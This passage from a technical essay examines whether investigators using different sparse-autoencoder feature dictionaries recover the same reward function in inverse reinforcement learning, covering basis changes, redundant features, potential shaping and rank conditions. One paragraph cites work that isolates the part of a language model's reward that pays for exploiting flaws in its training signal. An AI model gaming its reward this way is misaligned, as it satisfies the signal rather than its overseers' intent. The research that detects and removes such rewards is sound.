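# When different feature dictionaries give the same fitted reward function

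## Linear rewards, learned dictionaries and the argument to be tested

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. It produces a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action. An agent that maximised this function would behave as observed. Researchers commonly build the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are numerical properties of the situation such as speed or distance, and then fit the weights. They can choose the features by hand for a driving task, but nobody has a list of the right features for a large language model. Some researchers therefore take features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into many separate units.

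Different training runs of a sparse autoencoder, however, give different sets of units, so two investigators who study the same agent can end up with different features and weights. They may still have attributed the same goals to the agent, because two different-looking weighted sums can be the same function. How well this argument works depends on several assumptions, each of which can fail.

### Agents and rewards

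A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent acting over time. The agent moves through a set of states by choosing actions. After action a in state s, the next state is s′ with probability T(s′|s, a), regardless of earlier states and actions. The reward function r assigns a real number r(s, a) to each state-action pair, and a discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from r and searches for a policy that maximizes the expected sum of γᵗr(sₜ, aₜ) over the time steps t.

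IRL does the reverse and infers r from the policy. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, motivate it with highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the curb and much else, and can do this competently without being able to write down the weights. Abbeel and Ng wanted a policy that performs as well as the expert's, and they point out that their algorithm may reach one without recovering the expert's true reward. That isn't enough for an investigator who wants to know the goal itself, or for anyone who wants to predict what the agent will do in a changed environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the second of these as the reason to care about the specific reward.

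The specific reward is hard to infer from behaviour. If r is constant, every policy is optimal, so a constant reward fits any behaviour. An agent that simply maximises its reward makes the inference harder, because it typically uses a single action in each state. The observer learns which action is best there, but not by how much.

Much of the theory therefore assumes an entropy-regularised agent. At each step this agent receives, besides the reward, a bonus of λ times the entropy of its policy, where entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over the actions and λ > 0 sets the size of the bonus. Write V(s) for the highest expected discounted total, bonuses included, that the agent can obtain from state s. The soft value of an action is then

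Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)],

with the expectation over the next state s′, and the optimal policy is

π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/λ),

where the sign ∝ hides the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Every action keeps some positive probability, and the ratio between the probabilities of two actions reveals the difference in their soft values. Suppose that one of two available actions has a soft value 1 higher than the other. With λ = 1 the agent picks the better action about 73% of the time, with λ = 5 about 55%, and with λ = 0.1 almost always. An observer who knows λ and watches for long enough can estimate these frequencies by counting, and can work back from them to differences in soft value. Getting from soft values to rewards is a further step, because Q mixes the immediate reward with everything the agent expects afterwards.

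For language models the same exponential form appears with one change. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, study models after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training stage in which a model learns to produce responses that a learned proxy for human judgement scores highly. They treat the whole response τ to a prompt x as the thing chosen, and they measure the trained model π_E against the baseline model π₀ from before this stage:

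π_E(τ|x) ∝ π₀(τ|x) exp(R(x, τ)/β).

Here R is the reward to recover, and β has the same role as λ. R equals β times the logarithm of the factor by which training changed the probability of the response, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. If β = 1 and training made one response to a prompt ten times as likely but did not change the probability of another, the first response has a reward about 2.3 higher.

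### Rewards as weighted sums

A reward function on n states and m actions has nm values, far too many to estimate one by one in any realistic problem. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, already used linear approximations of the reward to cope with large state spaces, and the device has remained common. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it in the form

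r = Φw.

The matrix Φ has one row for each state-action pair and one column for each of d features, and the weight vector w has one coefficient for each feature. The reward of a pair is the sum of its feature values, each multiplied by its coefficient. In the driving case, one column might record whether the car has just collided and another whether it is in the middle lane. If their coefficients are −10 and 0.5, a collision in the middle lane has a reward of −9.5.

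Using features can greatly reduce the number of unknowns. Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a 128 by 128 grid divided into 64 square regions, with one feature per region, which replaced 16,384 unknown values with 64 weights. However, no weight vector exactly reproduces a reward outside the span of the features, which is the set of all functions of the form Φw. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward differs from a weighted sum by a small residual, their algorithm's loss in performance is at most proportional to the largest value of that residual.

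The reward function is the column of nm numbers on the left of the equation, and the weight vector contains the coefficients that produce it from a particular Φ. When no feature is redundant, the features form a basis of their span, so each reward in the span has exactly one weight vector. When some features are redundant, each reward in the span has infinitely many weight vectors.

### Sparse autoencoders as a source of features

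Someone who designs a grid can list its regions. The inputs and outputs of a language model are texts, and the properties of a text that might matter to the model have no such list. A sparse autoencoder offers candidates from inside the model. It takes the vector x of activations that the model produces at one layer for one position in a text, and it handles that vector in stages:

z = σ(Ex + b), x̂ = Dz + c.

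The encoder multiplies x by a matrix E and adds a bias b, which gives one number for each latent, or unit of the autoencoder. The activation function σ then sets most of these numbers to zero. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, while TopK keeps the K largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. The result is the vector of latent activations z. The decoder multiplies z by a second matrix D, whose columns are the latents' directions in activation space, and adds a bias c to produce the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to reduce the squared distance between x and x̂. ReLU autoencoders also need a penalty on the latent activations to keep them sparse, whereas TopK enforces sparsity directly.

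The dictionary is the learned set of latents, and it usually has many more latents than x has coordinates. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) use 16,384 latents with K = 64 on a middle layer of the small language model GPT-2, so at most 64 directions are used to reconstruct any one activation vector. In *SAFER*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe such directions as an overcomplete set of basis vectors, though they are not strictly a basis because they are linearly dependent. The latent activations, however, can be linearly independent as functions of the input because σ is nonlinear, even when there are thousands of latents and x has only a few hundred coordinates.

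To use the latents as reward features, the investigator runs the agent's network on each state-action pair, or on each prompt with its response, and enters the latent activations as a row of Φ. One advantage is that the dictionary may pick up properties nobody thought of beforehand, since the network presumably represents any property that the agent's behaviour depends on. Another is that many latents can be described in words, because people or other models can inspect the texts on which a latent is active and say what those texts have in common. A weighted sum of describable features then reads like a scorecard. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) raises the concern that the reward signals inside a trained language model stay hidden, and investigators who share that concern have an obvious reason to want such a scorecard.

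Two published systems come close to this design. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, trained a TopK autoencoder on the middle layer of Llama 3 models and placed a linear head on its latents, so that the score of a response is Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ. They fitted the weights to human preferences between pairs of responses, so the result models what human raters like rather than what a trained agent pursues. The latents helped with that task. The best version scored 73.6 on the benchmark RewardBench 2, compared with 68.4 when a randomly initialised layer of the same size replaced the pretrained encoder.

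Beigi and colleagues do start from an agent's behaviour, but they fit the reward before training a sparse autoencoder. They train a transformer to distinguish the trained model's responses from the baseline's, which yields a reward R. The network's last step is linear, R = u·h + constant, where h is its final internal representation and u is a fixed vector. They then train the sparse autoencoder on h and replace h with its reconstruction. This gives each latent a fixed coefficient, the dot product of u and the latent's decoder direction, and the reward becomes a weighted sum of latents plus the reconstruction error. Across their test settings, the recovered rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.89 or more.

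Learned dictionaries, however, vary with the random seed and the dictionary size. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that autoencoders with 131,000 latents, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B and differing only in random seed, shared about 30% of their features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) found that larger dictionaries contain some latents that smaller ones lack and others that combine several of the smaller ones' latents.

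### The argument

Suppose two investigators fit a reward to the same agent, one with dictionary A and the other with dictionary B. The argument that they find the same goal has four premises.

1. The agent's goal is a reward function that is linear in the features, so that r = Φw for some weight vector w.
2. Dictionaries A and B have the same span on the inputs that matter. Every reward that is a weighted sum of A's latents is also a weighted sum of B's, and the other way round.
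3. The agent's behaviour fixes one reward in that span, up to stated equivalences.
4. The fitting method depends on the reward function and not on the coordinates that describe it.

Therefore the two investigators obtain the same reward function, up to the equivalences in premise 3, even if their weight vectors are completely different.

Premise 1 concerns how the investigator models the agent. It requires only that some weighted sum account for what the agent does, and the network need not contain that sum anywhere. Beigi and colleagues similarly ask only for a reward that faithfully explains the change in behaviour, not the exact reward used in training.

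An example from Leask and colleagues helps with premise 2. They imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and a larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination. A reward for blue things takes one weight in the small dictionary and three equal weights in the large one, on blue circles, blue squares and blue triangles, but the function is the same. Only the large dictionary can express a reward for blue squares alone, because no sum of a colour term and a shape term gives that function. The two dictionaries therefore have different spans, and the argument covers only the reward for blue things.

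"Span" in premise 2 means the latent span, which is the set of weighted sums of latent activations as functions of the input, rather than the decoder span, which is the set of weighted sums of the decoder vectors in activation space. The inputs also need specifying, because two functions can agree on every text an investigator has sampled and disagree on others.

The equivalences in premise 3 must at least include adding a constant to the reward, which never changes the policy of an entropy-regularised agent. In general, they must also include potential shaping, a family of reward changes that cancel out along every trajectory. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several reward functions can induce the same policy.

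Common methods violate premise 4. Abbeel and Ng bound the length of the weight vector, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the sum of the absolute weights in their analysis of finite data. Either bound can allow a reward under one dictionary and exclude the same reward under another.

Premises 3 and 4 partly overlap. Given unlimited data and a method that fits the behaviour exactly, premise 3 determines the reward up to equivalence, so how the method treats coordinates matters little. With limited data, many rewards fit about equally well, and the method's inductive bias determines which one it selects. Premise 4 is then needed to ensure that this selection does not change with the dictionary.

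The four premises do not justify a claim about any single feature. Zhang and colleagues report a latent, number 60427, with a weight of +7.06 × 10⁻⁴, which the language model GPT-4o described as concerning ethical considerations. To conclude that ethical considerations as such raise the reward, we must also assume that the latent and its weight are more than products of one training run. We could assume that the dictionary is canonical, which for Leask and colleagues means that its units are unique, complete and indivisible. A weaker premise might be enough if it guaranteed that the latent recurs in other dictionaries with a similar weight. The problem also matters in practice, because Beigi and colleagues divide their reward, latent by latent, into a clean part and a part that rewards exploiting flaws in the training signal, and then retrain the model on the clean part. Two dictionaries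 can agree on the total reward but divide it differently, which would give the retrained models different targets.

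## Why a change of basis leaves a linear reward unchanged

Suppose an agent chooses once among four outcomes: having only a key, only an open door, both, or neither. Any function of the outcome can then be written as a list of four numbers, in that order. The feature φ₁ = (1, 0, 1, 0) records whether the agent has the key, and φ₂ = (0, 1, 1, 0) records whether the door is open. The agent's reward is r = (1, 2, 3, 0), so a key is worth 1, an open door 2, and the two values add. Three investigators each describe this reward with a different dictionary.

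| Dictionary | Features | Weights that give (1, 2, 3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| A | φ₁, φ₂ | (1, 2) |
| B | φ₁, φ₁ + φ₂ | (−1, 2) |
| C | φ₁, φ₂, φ₁ + φ₂ | (1 − t, 2 − t, t) for every number t |

The entry for B is correct because the feature φ₁ + φ₂ is (1, 1, 2, 0), and twice that minus φ₁ is (1, 2, 3, 0).

The agent chooses only once, so there are no future rewards to count, and the soft value of each outcome is just its reward. If λ = 1, the agent picks the outcomes with probabilities proportional to e¹, e², e³ and e⁰, or about 0.09, 0.24, 0.64 and 0.03. This calculation uses only the four reward values, so the probabilities are the same under all three dictionaries. No number of observed choices could therefore provide evidence for the weights (1, 2) in A over the weights (−1, 2) in B.

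### The span theorem

Take a feature matrix Φ with d columns and any invertible d × d matrix M. The columns of ΦM are new features, each a weighted sum of the old ones. Since MM⁻¹ is the identity matrix,

Φw = ΦMM⁻¹w = (ΦM)(M⁻¹w).

If the old features produce a reward with weights w, the new features produce the same reward with weights M⁻¹w. Conversely, multiplying the new features' weights by M gives the weights that produce the same reward from the old features. Both sets of features can therefore produce exactly the rewards in the column space of Φ.

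For the change from A to B, M has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). Applying the inverse to A's weights, (1, 2), gives B's weights, (−1, 2), as in the table. The key feature is the same in A and B, and the agent values keys exactly as before, but the feature's weight changes sign because the other feature in B already counts the key.

Any two bases Φ and Φ′ of the same span are related by an invertible matrix. Each column of Φ′ is a weighted sum of the columns of Φ, so Φ′ = ΦM for some matrix M. Likewise, Φ = Φ′N for some N, and therefore Φ = ΦMN. Since no column of Φ is redundant, MN must be the identity, so M is invertible. If the dictionaries have redundant features or different numbers of features, M and N need not be square, but matrices satisfying both equations still exist exactly when the spans are equal. The reward Φw can then still be written as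 Φ′(Nw).

Anything that depends only on the reward function, such as the best policy in a new environment, is the same in every basis. Weights are harder to compare because they change with the basis. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) faced this problem in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, where they recovered features and weights together. Their agent moved around a 5 × 5 grid with a home cell and a water cell, and the importance of each cell drifted over time. They looked for rewards that explained the policy and lay in a low-dimensional subspace, then chose a basis U for that subspace. Infinitely many choices of U are valid, each with its own weights, so they had to align U with the true features and then standardise the weights for shift and scale before comparing them with the true weights.

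They also computed optimal policies for the recovered reward in two altered grids, a test that the choice of U does not affect. In the grid with blocked passages, the resulting policy scored −1.2516 on their likelihood measure, compared with −1.2495 for the optimal policy for the true reward. The two baseline methods scored −1.3236 and −1.3546.

### Redundant dictionaries

Dictionary C has a second source of freedom. Its third feature is the sum of the other two, so raising the third weight by t and lowering the others by t changes nothing. In general, the null space of Φ is the set of vectors g with Φg = 0, and

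Φ(w + g) = Φw + Φg = Φw.

Two weight vectors give the same reward exactly when their difference lies in the null space of Φ. The dimension of this space is the number of features minus the rank of Φ. For C, it is 3 − 2 = 1, and the space is spanned by (−1, −1, 1). The weight vectors in C that give the same reward are therefore (1, 2, 0) + t(−1, −1, 1) for any real t. At t = 0, the weights are those of A, with the third feature unused. At t = 2, they are (−1, 0, 2), which are those of B, with the door feature unused. The shortest of these vectors is (0, 1, 1), at t = 1, which gives the key feature zero weight.

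Statisticians have long dealt with the same situation in regression. Christensen (2024), in *Double Descent*, treats the linear model Y = Xβ + e, where X holds the regressors, β the coefficients and e the errors. When some columns of X are redundant, least squares determines the fitted values Xβ but not the coefficients. His simplest case models each group's average as a shared constant plus an effect for that group. If three groups average 2, 4 and 6, one common convention sets the constant to 0 and the effects to 2, 4 and 6. Another sets the constant to the overall mean, 4, and the effects to −2, 0 and 2. A third uses the first group as the reference, with a constant of 2 and effects of 0, 2 and 4. The first group's effect is positive, negative or zero depending on the convention, but all three versions predict the same averages.

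Some combinations of coefficients have the same value under every such convention, and statisticians call them estimable. *The Four Types of Estimable Functions*, from the manual for the statistics package SAS, states that a weighted sum of the coefficients is estimable if and only if its list of multipliers is a weighted sum of the rows of X. In its example, the third regressor equals 2x₁ + 3x₂, and β₁ + 2β₃ is estimable although β₁ alone is not.

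By the same criterion, w₁ + w₃ and w₂ + w₃ are estimable in dictionary C. They equal 1 and 2 for every t, and are the rewards of the key-only and door-only outcomes. Each row of Φ belongs to one outcome, and multiplying it by w gives that outcome's reward. The estimable quantities of a linear reward are therefore its values and weighted sums of its values.

More data do not help identify the rest because, as Christensen points out, the distribution of the data depends on β only through Xβ. A Bayesian can put a prior on the unidentified part, but given the identified part, its posterior is the same as its prior. Similarly, after a million choices, an observer of the key-and-door agent knows the reward almost exactly, but for any given reward, the observer has the same beliefs about t as before the first choice.

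Biologists who model how a DNA or protein sequence determines some measured activity call these free directions gauge freedoms, a term from physics. Posfai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships*, define a gauge freedom of a linear model as a vector g with Xg = 0. Martí-Gómez, McCandlish and Kinney (2026), in *Gaugefixer*, give an example even smaller than dictionary C. Each sequence is a single letter, and the two possible letters have activities 0 and 2. The model has a constant and one parameter for each letter, and every parameter vector (z, −z, 2 − z) reproduces the two activities. Requiring the letter parameters to sum to zero selects (1, −1, 1), where the constant is the average activity and the letter parameters are deviations from it.

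Choosing such a convention after fitting is harmless because it rewrites the reward function without changing its predictions. Posfai and colleagues warn that penalizing the squared parameters during fitting also picks a unique parameter vector, but changes the predictions. Applied to a reward function, such a penalty would alter the goal.

Discarding redundant features would avoid the issue, but it can make the remaining parameters harder to interpret. A companion paper, *Symmetry, gauge freedoms, and the interpretability of sequence-function relationships* (Posfai, McCandlish and Kinney, 2025), compares two models with pairwise interactions between positions. For DNA sequences of ten letters, its formulas give 761 parameters for the redundant model and 436 for the compact one, although both describe the same functions. In the redundant model, each parameter belongs to a particular letter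 or pair of letters, so exchanging two letters only exchanges their parameters. In the compact model, the same exchange mixes parameters together, so they no longer stand for the effects of individual letters. Pruning a redundant dictionary to a basis may likewise remove the features that were easiest to describe.

#### Structural redundancy and too few inputs

The redundancy in the sequence models follows from the form of the features, and Martí-Gómez and colleagues stress that it does not depend on the type or amount of data. Redundancy is less clear-cut in sparse autoencoders. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that trained dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite decoder directions, d and −d. These directions are redundant, but the corresponding latents need not be redundant as reward features. If one latent computes max(0, u) and the other max(0, −u), neither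 is a multiple of the other, and their sum is the new function |u|.

Redundancy can also arise because the investigator has tested too few inputs. A matrix with 10,000 rows has a rank of at most 10,000, so a dictionary of 16,384 latents evaluated on 10,000 responses has a null space of at least 6,384 dimensions. Moving the weights within this null space leaves the reward unchanged on those 10,000 responses but may change it on others. In the key-and-door example, suppose the investigator has seen only "both" and "neither". There φ₁ and φ₂ are identical, and the weights (1, 2), (3, 0) and (0, 3) fit equally well. They give the key-only outcome rewards of 1, 3 and 0. These are three different goals that agree on the sample, whereas the weight vectors of dictionary C agree on every possible outcome.

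The distinction between weights and rewards also matters for tests of identifiability. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test for linear rewards that uses the policies of two experts with the same reward in different environments. The test sets up linear equations in the two experts' value functions and the d feature weights, and it succeeds only if the equations determine all of these unknowns. With dictionary C, the test always fails, even when the data determine the reward, because no data can determine t. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's condition uses the rank of Φ instead of the number of its columns. Adding a redundant feature does not change the rank, so their condition gives the same result for A and C.

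### Three kinds of non-uniqueness

People who call a fitted goal "not unique" may mean any of three things, and only one of them concerns the goal.

Dictionaries A and B are different bases for the same span. Gerasimov and colleagues report something similar in real autoencoders. They trained 96 of them on the same GPT-2 activations with different random seeds and called a feature unstable if it reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs. The unstable features' decoder vectors concentrated in a lower-dimensional region, with an effective rank of 59–65% of the full dimension, compared with about 80% for stable features. The region's main directions were nearly the same across runs, even though the individual features rarely reappeared. The researchers describe much of the seed dependence as "basis ambiguity". However, their evidence concerns the decoder span, not the latent span.

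A linear reward is unchanged by every invertible M, but identifiability of the dictionary itself is a much stricter condition. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* requires that independent training runs on unlimited data yield approximately the same dictionary and latent activations, apart from order and sign. Reordering and sign changes correspond to matrices M with a single nonzero entry, 1 or −1, in each row and column.

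There is some evidence that this extra freedom is smaller in practice than the algebra permits. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that each of a model's representations is an exact sum of a few features from a large set, and that the inputs cover every combination of that many features. They prove that the efficient dictionary is then unique up to order, that no other dictionary uses fewer features per input, and that any smaller one needs at least twice as many features for some inputs. Sparsity rules out the alternatives. Dictionary A describes the key-only outcome with one active feature, whereas B needs two, even though both dictionaries have the same span.

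Peng and colleagues tested their theory on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger autoencoders, the largest of which had 131,072 latents. If the theory is right, investigators with complete and efficient dictionaries would have the same features and therefore the same span, so they would not need the span theorem, though it would still hold. The theorem still matters for features without matches and for anyone whose dictionary is not efficient in the theory's sense.

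Because dictionary C is redundant, infinitely many weights on the key feature give the same reward. This ambiguity arises even with one dictionary and one training run. A convention such as t = 0 removes it without changing the reward.

Different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Adding 1 to every reward in the running example gives (2, 3, 4, 1), which leads to the same choice probabilities. This is a different function, and no change of weights within A, B or C produces it, because every feature in them is zero when the agent has neither item. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats constant shifts and positive rescalings as choices of units, and calls rewards behaviourally equivalent if they produce the same behaviour in every environment. Other pairs of rewards produce the same behaviour in only one environment, and then the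 investigator doesn't know which goal the agent has. A better basis or a rule for redundant weights can't resolve that uncertainty.

### When the spans differ

If one span contains the other, the investigator with the smaller dictionary may be unable to express the agent's reward. Suppose the only feature is φ₁ + φ₂, which counts items. Every available reward is then a multiple of (1, 1, 2, 0), which rules out the agent's reward, (1, 2, 3, 0). A maximum likelihood fit to unlimited choices by the example agent gives about (1.42, 1.42, 2.85, 0), in which keys and doors are worth the same. This fit predicts that the agent takes the key alone 16% of the time and the door alone 16% of the time. The true figures are 9% and 24%, so in this case the investigator can detect the error from the agent's behaviour. A second investigator with the feature 2(φ₁ + φ₂) would have the same span and fit the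 same wrong reward. Investigators with equal spans agree on the reward, but it is correct only if the span contains the agent's reward.

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) studies how much performance a learner can lose because of such a gap. The teacher's reward is linear in some features, with a weight vector w* of length 1, while the learner sees only certain weighted sums of those features. The learner cannot detect changes in the features that leave all these sums the same. The teaching risk is the length of the part of w* that lies along these undetectable directions. If the learner's policy matches the teacher's perfectly as far as the learner can see, their true performance differs by at most the teaching risk times the distance between their average discounted features.

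In one example, five cells in a row have rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner can detect only the middle cell, whose reward is zero, so the teaching risk is 1, its maximum. The learner can't distinguish a teacher who heads for the right-hand end and stays near it from one who does the same at the left-hand end. It may therefore adopt either behavior, one of which is the worst possible.

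If the teacher's features are not redundant, the teaching risk is zero exactly when the teacher's reward lies in the learner's span. That span can still be much smaller than the teacher's. When the risk is above zero, its size depends partly on the teacher's choice of basis. For the key-and-door reward, a learner who sees only φ₁ + φ₂ faces a risk of 0.32 if the teacher uses the features of A and 0.45 if the teacher uses those of B.

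When two spans overlap and neither contains the other, both investigators can express the agent's reward only if it lies in the intersection, which may be small. If dictionary B's second feature is capped at 1, it records whether the agent has at least one item, and its values are (1, 1, 1, 0) instead of (1, 1, 2, 0). The capped and uncapped features are active on exactly the same outcomes, so an investigator who compared only where they fire could easily take them for the same feature. But combined with φ₁, the capped feature gives only rewards in which the key alone is worth as much as both items together. The only rewards this span shares with A's are therefore the multiples of φ₁. A and the capped B can both express the reward of an agent that cares only about keys, but only A can express the reward (1, 2, 3, 0).

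Even this much overlap is guaranteed only because the example is small. All these features are zero on "neither", which leaves three dimensions, and two planes through the origin of a three-dimensional space must share a line. With more inputs, the spans may have no reward in common except the one that is zero everywhere. This can happen with two dictionaries of 16,384 linearly independent latents each, evaluated on 32,768 inputs.

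## When behaviour picks out one reward within the span

Premise 3 is that the agent's behaviour fixes one reward in the span, up to stated equivalences. The key-and-door agent chooses only once, so its choices fix the four rewards up to a constant. The reward is harder to identify when an agent acts over time, because the agent may take an action for its immediate reward or for the situation it leads to, and either motive can produce the same choices.

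### Potential shaping

Take any function η that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + η(s) − γ E[η(s′)].

This change is potential shaping, and η is the potential. Along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the added terms after discounting are η(s₀) − γη(s₁), then γη(s₁) − γ²η(s₂), and so on. Everything after η(s₀) cancels, so the agent's total discounted reward changes by an amount that depends only on its starting state, and the best policy stays the same. If η equals c in every state, shaping adds (1 − γ)c to every reward, so constant shifts are a special case.

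For an entropy-regularised agent, Cao and colleagues prove that shaping is the only ambiguity. The policy formula gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and writing out Q and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

An observer who knows λ can compute the first term from the agent's choices. The other two terms are shaping with V as the potential, and the observer doesn't know V, because it depends on the reward. Cao and colleagues show that any function of the state could be V. For each function, there is exactly one reward that makes the observed policy optimal and has that function as its value function. With n states, the candidate rewards therefore form an n-dimensional family.

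Counting unknowns gives the same result. With n states and m actions, the reward has nm values. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy supplies only n(m − 1) independent numbers, which is n too few. An investigator can always get a single reward by assuming something about V. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods tacitly treat V as constant, which amounts to assuming that the agent ignores the future.

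### The rank condition

Features offer a less arbitrary way to narrow the family, since most of the candidates may lie outside their span. Let E − γP be the matrix with one row for each state-action pair and one column for each state, such that (E − γP)η lists the amounts that shaping with potential η adds. Its column space, the shaping space, contains every possible shaping change. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that behaviour identifies the reward exactly if

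rank[Φ, E − γP] = rank Φ + rank(E − γP),

where the brackets place the two matrices side by side. (Their full result also covers agents under safety constraints, which add further columns.) The ranks add up in this way exactly when the span of the features and the shaping space have only the zero function in common. Suppose that two rewards in the span both explain the behaviour. Their difference lies in the span, and by the result of Cao and colleagues it also lies in the shaping space, so it must be zero.

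Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour state the condition as sufficient, since their result also allows further restrictions on the weights. Without such restrictions, the condition is also necessary, because adding a nonzero shaping function from the span to the agent's reward gives another reward in the span with the same behaviour.

A world with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, "stay" and "move", is small enough to check by hand. Both actions always work, and γ = 0.9. List the state-action pairs as staying in 0, staying in 1, moving from 0 and moving from 1. A potential with values η₀ and η₁ then adds

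(0.1η₀, 0.1η₁, η₀ − 0.9η₁, η₁ − 0.9η₀).

The feature "in state 1" is (0, 1, 0, 1). To match its first two entries, η₀ must be 0 and η₁ must be 10, but then the third entry is −9 instead of 0. The feature is therefore not a shaping function, so the combined rank is 3 = 1 + 2 and the condition holds.

The agent's choices confirm this. Let the reward for being in state 1 be w, with λ = 1. Both states offer the same two destinations, so state 1 is worth exactly w more than state 0. From either state, the log odds that the agent goes to state 1 next are 0.9w. If w = 1, it does so 71% of the time, and an observer who sees 71% can infer that w = 1.

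If we add the feature "in state 0" with weight w₀, and w₁ is the weight on "in state 1", the log odds become 0.9(w₁ − w₀), so we can learn only the difference between the weights from behaviour. The combined rank is still 3, but the condition now requires 2 + 2 = 4. The two spaces share the constant function, which shaping produces with η₀ = η₁ = 10. This failure is harmless for most purposes, and an investigator who wants the reward only up to a constant can accept a rank that is one too low whenever the shared constant function is the reason.

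With a different second feature, behaviour doesn't pick out one reward. Let "heads for state 1" equal 1 when the agent stays in state 1 or moves from state 0, which gives (0, 1, 1, 0). The potential η₀ = 0, η₁ = 1 adds (0, 0.1, −0.9, 1), which is "in state 1" minus 0.9 times "heads for state 1". A reward of 1 for being in state 1 therefore leads to the same policy as a reward of 0.9 for heading there, and no amount of observation in this world can show which of the two an agent values.

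| Features | rank Φ | Combined rank | Rank required | What behaviour fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in state 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | the reward |
| in state 1, listed twice | 1 | 3 | 3 | the reward, but not the two weights |
| in state 1, in state 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | the reward up to a constant |
| in state 1, moves | 2 | 4 | 4 | the reward |
| in state 1, heads for state 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | the reward up to a shaping change that is not constant |
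| one feature per state-action pair | 4 | 4 | 6 | the reward up to any shaping change |

Both ranks that involve Φ depend only on its column space, so if the condition holds for one basis of a span, it holds for every basis of that span. Redundant features make no difference either, as the second row of the table shows. Premise 3 can therefore hold for an overcomplete dictionary even though the dictionary's weights are not unique.

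### How wide a dictionary can be

The condition sets a ceiling on the number of independent features. The matrix E − γP has rank n. To see this, suppose that some potential added zero everywhere. Then η(s) would equal γ E[η(s′)] in every state, including the state where |η| is largest, and there |η| could be at most γ times itself. Since γ < 1, η must be zero. The combined matrix has nm rows, so its rank is at most nm, and the condition can hold only if

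rank Φ ≤ nm − n = n(m − 1).

This is also the number of independent quantities in the policy, so it is the largest number of unknowns that the policy can determine. The span can have one more dimension if the reward only needs to be identified up to an unknown constant.

An environment with 10,000 states and two actions has 20,000 state-action pairs, and the ceiling on the span's dimension is 10,000. A dictionary of 16,384 latents that are linearly independent on those pairs therefore fails, whatever the latents represent, while a dictionary of 4,000 might pass. Enlarging a span can easily cause a failure but never repairs one, because the larger span still contains every shaping function in the smaller one. Someone who moves to a wider dictionary to avoid missing anything may therefore lose an identification that the narrower dictionary had.

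Behaviour may fail to pick out one reward even when the span is under the ceiling. Cao and colleagues study rewards that depend on the state alone, which form the span of n state indicators. When actions have deterministic effects, they link two states if the agent can reach both in one step from some common state. Behaviour then identifies a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if these links connect all the states. On a chessboard where every action takes the agent to an adjacent square, the squares reachable from a common square always have the same colour, so no link joins white to black. Adding 1 to the reward of every white square and subtracting 1/γ from every black one does not change behaviour, even though the span is far below the ceiling. If the agent may also stay put, some links join white squares to black ones, and behaviour identifies the reward up to a constant.

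A random subspace below the ceiling would meet the shaping space only at zero, with probability one, but learned latents aren't random. An agent's network plausibly represents how promising the current state is and how promising the next state will be after each action. If the latent span contains both a potential and its expected next value, it also contains the corresponding shaping function. In that case, a dictionary that captures the agent's planning well could be poor at isolating its goal.

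For a language model that gives a single response to a prompt, the same algebra applies with γ = 0. The prompt is the state, and the shaping functions are all functions of the prompt alone. Behaviour therefore cannot determine the weight of a latent that depends only on the prompt's topic, but this does not affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt. The ceiling still applies, and with 1,000 prompts and eight responses to each, it is 7,000 independent latents.

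Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compared two sets of features in a grid of 36 cells. The narrow set had an indicator for each of the 20 boundary cells, and the wide set had one for every cell. The agent received a reward of 0.5 in two of the cells, and two constraints limited the time it could spend in certain regions. Only the narrow set passed the version of the rank test that includes the constraints. When fitted to the expert's exact behaviour with the constraints in place, both sets reproduced that behaviour almost perfectly. The researchers then lifted the constraints and compared how often the expert and the learner visited each state-action pair. The total difference was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ for the narrow set and 0.021 for the wide one.

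Shaping explains only part of the trouble with the wide set. An indicator for every cell can also reproduce the constraint costs, so the fit could fail to separate what the agent disliked from what it was forbidden to do. The true reward also lay in the narrow set's span, an advantage that an investigator cannot count on.

### Observing more than one environment

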